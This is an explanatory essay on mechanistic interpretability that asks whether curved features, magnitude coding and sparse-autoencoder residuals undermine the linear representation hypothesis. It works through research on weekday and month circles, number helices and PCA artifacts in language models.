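# Do curved, magnitude-coded and unexplained activations show that linear features are not a neural network's real units?

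## What does it mean to say that a network is made of linear features?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network's activation, the list of numbers inside it at a given moment, is a sum of directions. Each direction stands for one property of the input, and the amount of that direction in the sum represents how strongly the property is present. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have built many of their methods on this claim, but they disagree about how much of it is true. Some concepts seem to lie along circles and curves, which a single direction can't represent. The size of an activation may carry information that its direction lacks. The tools that split activations into directions also leave part of every activation unexplained. How much these problems weaken the hypothesis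 depends on what "linear" means, because the word covers several claims, and some could be false while others are true.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. One can picture this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

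In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update as an equation:

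$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is the output of a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Layers only add to the vector, so to erase something, a layer has to add its negative.

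The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so they are not its units. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so rotating the whole space and rotating the matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Inside an MLP, the individual entries do have a special status because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. These entries are the neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose them as a basic unit in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

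The stream also has few dimensions for the number of neurons that write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

### Features as directions

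The idea that directions carry meaning goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned it into a definition. A representation is linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the presence of several features at strengths $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ gives the activation vector

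$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots$$

For a property that comes in degrees, such as how positive a review is, the feature's strength tracks the degree. For something like the Eiffel Tower, it tracks how strongly the model represents the text as being about the tower. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction. The vector is a linear function of the features, but the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

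Linear codes are efficient, which makes them likely but doesn't rule out others. A neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so its output is already a strength along a direction. The next layer can then pick out the feature in one step, whereas it would need several to decode a nonlinear code. What a network learns about a direction also carries over to new combinations of features.

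A feature is harder to define. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". Restricting features to properties that people understand would exclude, say, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered and chemists had not. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Usage has since broadened, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions, elements of learned dictionaries and parts of circuits. It helps to distinguish a *feature*, the hypothesised thing in the network, from a *latent*, an element that a researcher's tool has learned and that may or may not match a feature.

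### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than the space has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

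A flat plane is enough to show the mechanism. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 2 and the other two are absent, so the activation vector is $(2, 0)$. We read a feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives 2 for feature 1 and −1 for each of the others. The two −1s are interference, and a ReLU removes them because it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The readings are then 2, 0 and 0, which exactly match the strengths of the three features, even though the vector has only two dimensions.

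Without the ReLU there would be nothing to gain. For a purely linear network with equally important features, the cost that Elhage and colleagues use comes to

$$\sum_i \left(1-\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\right)^2$$

where the left-hand sum charges for features that the network fails to store and the right-hand sum charges for interference. The triangle stores all three features but pays for six overlaps at ¼ each, 1.5 in total. A network that dropped one feature and gave the other two perpendicular directions would pay 1. Shortening the triangle's arrows brings its cost down to 1 as well, but never lower. Put the ReLU in, and for inputs with one active feature the triangle costs nothing.

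This method depends on features being rarely active. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the vector is $(1, \sqrt3)$ and each feature reads as 1, half its true value. If all three are active at strength 2, they cancel and the vector is zero. Fitting more directions into the plane causes errors even when only one feature is active. With five directions, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 2 produces a false reading of about +0.62 on each neighbour, and a ReLU doesn't remove it because it is positive. Subtracting 0.62 from every reading before the ReLU removes the false readings but also lowers the true one to 1.38.

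Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the number of features that can fit in a layer depends on how they are read. The word "linear" tends to hide the difference between writing features into a vector as a sum and reading each one back with a single dot product. Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If every feature must be read with a dot product, about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and the number cannot be much lower. In both cases the number of stored features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, but linear reading requires many more dimensions when many features are active together.

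Their framework also lets the vector that reads a feature differ from the vector that writes it. Low interference requires only that each reading vector be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' writing vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders

An outside observer of a real network sees only activation vectors, and has to guess both the directions and the strengths. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few latents at a time. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, it computes

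$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\right)$$

The top line is the encoder. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, subtracts a learned centre $\mathbf{b}_d$, multiplies by the matrix $W_e$ (one row for each of $m$ latents), adds a bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ for each latent, and applies the ReLU. The result $\mathbf{f}$ lists the strengths of the $m$ latents, most of them zero. The next line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is a unit vector in the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength in $\mathbf{f}$, plus the centre.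 In the loss, $X$ is the set of training vectors, the squared term measures the reconstruction error, $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum.

The penalty uses the sum of strengths as a substitute for the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column.

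Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They deliberately chose a weak method because stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums might find features that the network itself cannot access. An encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU is about as powerful as the network's own layers.

The difference $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the remainder, which papers also call SAE error or dark matter. It can be large even when the dictionary is correct. In the triangle example, an SAE could have exactly the right three directions for both encoder and decoder, with no biases. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, its encoder would output 1 for each, and the reconstruction would be half the true vector. The penalty also adds error. For a lone feature of strength $a$, the loss along its direction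 is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a-\lambda/2$, so even an ideal SAE of this type slightly underestimates the feature's strength.

### The claims inside "linear"

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a general formula that makes it possible to pull the claims apart. For an input $s$, it says

$$\mathbf{x}(s) = \sum_{i\in F(s)} \rho_i(s)\,\mathbf{v}_i(s)$$

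where $F(s)$ is the set of features present in the input, $\rho_i(s)$ is a positive number for the intensity of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i(s)$ is an arrow of length one inside a subspace reserved for that feature. The usual linear representation hypothesis asserts four things about this formula:

- Features are one-dimensional. The arrow $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the same for every input, and only its length varies.
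- Features add and scale. Two features together give the sum of what each gives alone, and a more intense feature gives a longer arrow with the same meaning.
- Few features are active at once, so $F(s)$ is small compared with the number of features the network stores.
- The sum is complete. The equals sign holds literally, with nothing left over.

People who defend or attack "the" hypothesis often have only some of these in mind. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, dispute the one-dimensionality but keep the sparse sum. In response, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of *Toy Models*, conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he proposed using "linear" only for how features behave under addition and scaling, which he called "composition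 as addition" and "intensity as scaling", regardless of how many dimensions a feature has.

Olah thinks this property is much the more fundamental of the two, because researchers rely on it to analyse weights. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $W(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}) = W\mathbf{u}+W\mathbf{v}$. If features add, a researcher can work out what the matrix does to each feature separately and then sum the results. If one feature's contribution changed shape whenever another was present, that method would fail, and so would most of the field's analysis of weights. Losing one-dimensionality matters far less. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle. As long as intensity scales, each point of the circle lies on a ray from the origin, and the ray for Tuesday has a fixed meaning. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) can still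 detect Tuesday along one direction, and a researcher can still push the model towards Tuesday by adding one vector. Both methods work even though the circle has infinitely many such rays and none of them is special.

I would be a mistake, though, to think that several dimensions come free.

If one feature could occupy the whole space, the formula would fit any activation vector. Engels and colleagues therefore require that the subspaces be small and nearly perpendicular, and that no feature split into simpler ones. Olah also suggested that a dot product should recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. Neighbouring points on a curve are almost parallel, which may make them hard for a network to distinguish, so it may bend the curve through extra dimensions to separate them. Olah was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

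### Units or description?

Bricken and colleagues point out that even if all four claims held, it would remain unclear whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". A realist thinks the directions are the network's units, so an account in other terms would misdescribe the network. An instrumentalist thinks they are a good way of describing the network, to be judged against other descriptions by usefulness.

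The triangle's three arrows sum to zero, so the vector $(2, 0)$ equals both $2\mathbf{d}_1$ and $3\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2+\mathbf{d}_3$. The first is sparser because it uses fewer arrows. The realist thinks that choosing the sparser description matches something in how the network computes, while the instrumentalist thinks the choice reflects a preference of the people describing it.

Realism about features is easier to defend in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of theirs, with some justification, since they put the features into the data and trained the network to reconstruct them. Nobody has such a list of features for a language model, so realists have to argue from the success of explanations that use features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) borrows the argument from the philosophy of science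 that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist, and applies it to explanations of networks. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic, but they take the recurrence of similar features across models as a hint that features exist beyond any one model.

However, being able to read a property along a direction is weak evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes a hypothetical network with a separate unit for each pairing of a colour with a shape. A linear probe would easily detect "red" in this network by adding up the units for red things, even though the network has no "red" feature.

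*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) comes close to the instrumentalist position. It calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some features well. A realist can accept this and look for what the directions approximate, since an approximation must approximate something. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges the most ambitious form of realism, which holds that features of this kind are all that a network represents.

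### Where each challenge would land

If networks really use curved structure, some of their features are not one-dimensional. A concept that lies on a circle has a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ whose direction changes with the concept's value. Addition, scaling, sparsity and completeness can all still hold, as long as the circle stays in its own small subspace and shrinks towards zero as intensity falls. A realist would have to replace single directions with subspaces or curves as the units, while an instrumentalist could keep covering the curve with many directions and ask only whether that is awkward.

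Magnitude coding challenges the scaling property, which makes it the more dangerous of the two on Olah's ranking. A longer vector can mean more of the same thing without causing a problem. But if strength 1 along some direction stands for one thing and strength 3 along the same direction stands for another, the direction has no fixed meaning. Layer normalization in transformers may discourage this, because it rescales the whole vector before a layer processes it and so favors codes that survive rescaling. It does not rule out magnitude coding, since it preserves the size of one component *relative to the rest*.

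The remainder bears on completeness only once someone has shown that it comes from the network and not from the dictionary. Olah has suggested that many features may be too rare for any SAE to find. For example, Claude, Anthropic's language model, has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while an SAE with 13 million latents found features for some of the city's neighbourhoods but not for the shops. If such missing features made up the whole remainder, all four claims could still be true. If the remainder came from many weak features that are always active, sparsity would be false, but the sum might still be complete. The remainder would count against completeness only if it included a part of the activation that no sum of features could capture, however large the dictionary.

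## How were circular features found, and does the model use them?

Weekdays and months are the standard examples of concepts that lie on circles. Engels and colleagues found these circles by searching sparse autoencoders for groups of related latents. They then tested whether language models rely on the circles to count forward in days or months. Their interventions are good evidence that a model uses position on the circle to identify the day, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the counting also happens on the circle.

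### Searching a dictionary for circles

Each SAE latent is a single direction, so an SAE can't learn a circle as one latent. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle in a plane. An SAE with only two latents needs both of them for every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with more latents can spread them around the circle and use only the nearest few for each point. An SAE with ten latents did this when Engels and colleagues trained it on an artificial circle. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, so high cosine similarity between them (the dot product of two vectors of length one) is a recognisable trace of the circle.

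The search had three steps:

1. Group the latents into clusters by cosine similarity.
2. Take one cluster at a time, set every other latent to zero and reconstruct the activations, skipping inputs for which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Plot the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

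In GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly half of the clusters. One cluster had the days of the week in order around a circle, another had the months, and another had the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they looked at about 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found circles for the days and months, but not the years. In Mistral's circles, "winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

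That is a small number of features from about 2,500 plots, and Engels and colleagues don't know why. They may have failed to recognise some features, most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, their clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which the plots showed as distance from the centre, so the whole shape is more like a cone than a ring. This fits Olah's version of linearity, which only requires intensity to scale.

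### Adding days as angles

A circle would be convenient for adding days of the week. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. The day five days after Friday is at Friday's angle, 205.7 degrees, plus the angle for five days, 257.1 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for Wednesday. On a straight number line, the sum would be 4 + 5 = 9, and the model would need an extra step to subtract 7 whenever the total exceeds 6.

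A network holds coordinates and not angles, so it would have to compute

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b$$

For Friday plus five days, the top line gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97) ≈ −0.22 and the bottom line gives about 0.97, which are Wednesday's coordinates. Researchers had already found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained only on modular addition.

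To see whether large models do the same, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has circles for both but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having the circle is not enough to do the sum. But Llama and Mistral did very poorly on the same problems written as plain modular arithmetic.

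### Moving a day around the circle

A model might not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations, so Engels and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether its answers changed. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at the day's token to that day's ideal point on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they put in Thursday's ideal point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, to stop the model from recovering "Monday" from a copy elsewhere in the vector. They then compared the logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens) of the old correct answer and the new one.

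The researchers also copied the entire activation from a prompt about Thursday, which sets an upper limit on the effect of any such change. In the early layers, changing the circle alone worked almost as well, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying the top five principal components from the Thursday prompt, but I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the five-component version left the rest of the activation in place, including any trace of Monday. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

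Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at points in the plane at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the model's answer followed the angle.

The experiments above used a circle fitted to the task's own prompts. The plane found by clustering, without using the task, worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's logit minus the new one's averaged −2.01 with the clustered plane and −2.58 with the fitted circle, where a lower number means a stronger push towards the new answer. When both were reused at layer 6 without refitting, the clustered plane still reached −2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect (0.03). The plane found with the SAE therefore seems more robust than the circle fitted with the probe.

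These interventions show that the plane encodes the starting day and that later layers use this information, but not how the model adds. Each intervention changed the starting day before the model combined it with the number of days to count, and a model that looked up each of seven regions of the plane in a table would have responded in the same way.

### The number helix

For ordinary addition, the evidence reaches further into the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In GPT-J's activations for whole numbers, they found one direction that rises roughly in a straight line with the number, together with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They combined these into one formula, in which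 the activation for the number $a$ is a fixed matrix times the list

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With a single period $T$, this is a helix, with the number going round a circle as it moves along a line. With four periods, it goes round four circles at once. Its position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

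To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation for one number with the formula's version of another and measured how much the logit of the matching answer rose. Swapping in the other number's real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. On the final token, where the answer forms, the helix for $a+b$ did better at some layers than 27 principal components. They conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, in which attention carries the two helices to the final token, MLPs in the middle layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer.

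The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so models probably use some other structure in their representations of numbers for those tasks.

### Would any smooth data give a circle?

Statisticians have known for decades that methods like PCA can bend data into curves. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) trace the discovery of these "horseshoes" to D. Kendall, who was trying to order archaeological finds by date, and count hundreds of examples since. In one, ecological data from Belgium formed a horseshoe that mostly followed altitude. Goel (2007) found horseshoes in US House of Representatives votes and showed that they appear when data have a hidden order but only the distances between near neighbours are accurate.

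A simple model shows where the bend comes from. Items sit in a row, and the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is $\rho^{|i-j|}$, with $\rho$ below 1, so similarity fades with distance. *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* analyses this case. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* explains that the centred table of distances between such items acts much like a second derivative, and that the patterns a second derivative changes only in size are waves. The leading component is roughly half a wave, low at one end of the row and high at the other. The next is roughly a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, even though the items differ only in their position in the row.

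Neuroscience has its own version. In a commentary on work by Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that the patterns such methods produce can be intuitive and still mislead. Shinn's "phantom oscillations" are waves that PCA finds in data that contain none. Small differences in timing can be enough, as *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows with a toy example. If every neuron follows the same signal $z(t)$ but neuron $i$ is early by a small time $\tau_i$, its response is

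$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

and PCA reports a second component shaped like the slope of the signal, though there was only ever one signal.

According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component of these phantom oscillations has a different frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance. A closed circle needs two components of the *same* frequency, a quarter of a turn apart. An arch of days would also leave Sunday far from Monday. So the weekday and month circles are not ordinary horseshoes. Chance is a poor explanation too, because PCA gets no information about the calendar. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, and twelve points in nearly 20 million. The evidence for a circle of years in GPT-2 is weaker, because there is no reason for 1999 to be next to 1900, and an arch with its ends close together would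 look much like a circle.

A subtler version of the objection survives. Perhaps the circle is really there in the activations, but only as an imprint of the text the model learned from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from how often words occur near each other. For two months, they find, this depends mainly on the gap between them, so that March relates to May much as June does to August. They prove that a word embedding trained on such statistics gives each month, up to a constant, the coordinates

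$$\left[a_1\cos\pi x,\ a_1\sin\pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \ldots\right]$$

where $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year and the sizes $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ shrink. The leading pair traces a circle once a year. The next pair goes round twice, on a smaller scale, and a plot of the top two components leaves it out. For concepts that don't wrap around, such as historical years, the same theory predicts an open curve. Both predictions held in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

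Even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, the embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. This is because other words also indicate the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle, but number words were not.

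I think this answers the objection that the circle is an artifact of PCA, but strengthens the wider objection that the model may not use it. Word embeddings do no arithmetic and still contain the circle, as does GPT-2, which can't do the sums. The circle is therefore evidence about the training text, and we can find out whether a model uses it only by intervening on it.

### Adding on different circles

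In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) followed the calendar sums through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the addition happens elsewhere, in the MLP of layer 18. They looked for small subspaces of the activation whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the final token, swapping the starting month or the number to add worked more than 95% of the time just before that MLP. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could now swap the answer itself.

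If the model did this by turning the weekday or month circle, the answer should appear on that circle at the same point, but it doesn't. Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probes of Engels and colleagues. They found the circle at the starting day's token throughout the model, but could not reliably find one at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

At layer 18, the model represents the answer as an ordinary number. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues moved the contents of the answer subspace from a month prompt into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Month prompts that shared the answer March but had sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers. Even for month problems that the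 model got wrong, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions, which shows that in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

The model does use circles for the addition itself, but they are the number circles of Kantamneni and Tegmark, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. Most of the addition is done by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero only cut it to 86%. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 10 each add a small vector in the same plane, and the sum of these vectors points at 2, the last digit of 22. This seems to me better evidence for two-dimensional features than the weekday circle is, because the neurons write in different directions and the angle of their sum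 gives the digit.

These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions. If later layers read the starting day from the weekday circle and translate it into a number, moving the day around the circle will change the answer whatever method of addition follows. But the findings do count against Engels and colleagues' suggestion that Mistral's late layers may use a Clock-like algorithm. They based this on a circle for the answer, which they found in layer 25 after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number to add could explain separately. In Llama 3.1, the answer's circle appears only after the sum is finished. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward counting in one model, so Mistral may work differently. They also did not work out how Llama 3.1 turns 14 into February.

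### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between them, such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues tested this with phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in layer 30 of Mistral. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the circle represents time as continuous.

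Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) seemed to strengthen the case in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, the model's answers passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line instead made probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

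Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, disagree with both readings. They point out that layer 28 is close to the output, so a blend of two days there turns fairly directly into a blend of two answers. When they moved the activation along the curve at layer 2 instead, the model's behaviour barely changed near each weekday and then switched quickly on the way to the next. They also mapped how strongly a small nudge at each point of the plane affects later layers. Nudges had little effect in seven strips running outwards from the centre, one for each day, and more effect in the regions between them. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie where nudges have little effect, which suggests that such inputs don't normally produce activations between days.

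They reproduced the shift for early and late times, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. This suggests that the model represents the time of day almost entirely in directions outside the circle.

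Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the sentence weighted the two days more evenly.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the weekday circle is much less of a problem for one-dimensional features than it first appeared. It would be seven directions, one per day, that happen to be arranged in calendar order. In the plane of the circle alone, neighbouring days would be 51 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.62, but the smaller, faster waves that Karkada and colleagues predict would give them more dimensions in which to differ.

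The evidence for seven separate states is not conclusive. The scores for the weekday names themselves account for much of the pattern of calm and sensitive regions, though a weaker version remained without them. Nobody fully understands why calm regions form. Weekdays are also an unusually easy concept to find in separate pieces, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on something that varies continuously, such as colour.

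## When is a group of dimensions one feature, and when is it several?

Two numbers locate any point on a circle in a plane, so a defender of one-dimensional features could describe the weekday circle as two of them, a cosine and a sine. They could also describe it as seven, one per day. Whether either description is fair depends on what makes several dimensions a single feature. Engels and colleagues answered this statistically, using only the distribution of the feature's values. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to look instead at what the network does with the dimensions.

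### Separable features and mixtures

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that assigns a list of numbers to some inputs and is inactive on the rest. Over all the text on which it is active, these lists form a cloud of points. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ of the cloud,

$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix}$$

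divides its coordinates into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The cloud is *separable*, meaning that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Knowing $\mathbf{a}$ then gives no information about $\mathbf{b}$.
- The cloud is a *mixture*, meaning that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$. A share $w$ of the points have $\mathbf{b}$ exactly zero, which is what $\delta(\mathbf{b})$ expresses, and the rest form a cloud that doesn't overlap with them.

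If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible.

Their example of a mixture is dog breed, stored with one direction per breed. A dog is a poodle or a beagle, so those two directions are never active together. Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of a place, which they assume vary independently. Latitude and longitude therefore count as two features, even though they always occur together. Any Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in several dimensions) is also separable, because its coordinates become independent once the axes line up with its longest and shortest directions.

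### Measuring the degree

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $\mathbf{a}$ reveals about $\mathbf{b}$, and the minimum runs over all the ways of splitting the rotated cloud. A low score means that the feature is close to separable. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

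$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; \mathbb{P}\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\right]}\right)$$

The score is the share of points in the cloud that fall inside a thin straight band, with the band's direction $\mathbf{v}$ and position $c$ chosen to maximise that share. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the points from its centre line. A high score suggests a mixture, because many of the points then lie on a slice with fewer dimensions.

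Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 show how the scores work. Their coordinates $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, since every point $(x, y)$ has a partner at $(x, -y)$ and the average of $xy$ is therefore zero. But the coordinates are far from independent, because $x$ determines $y$ up to its sign. If $x$ is 0, for example, $y$ must be 1 or −1. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. For an infinitely thin circle, the mutual information between them is infinite. Engels and colleagues get finite scores because they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each of 1,000 rotations and estimate the mutual information from the counts.

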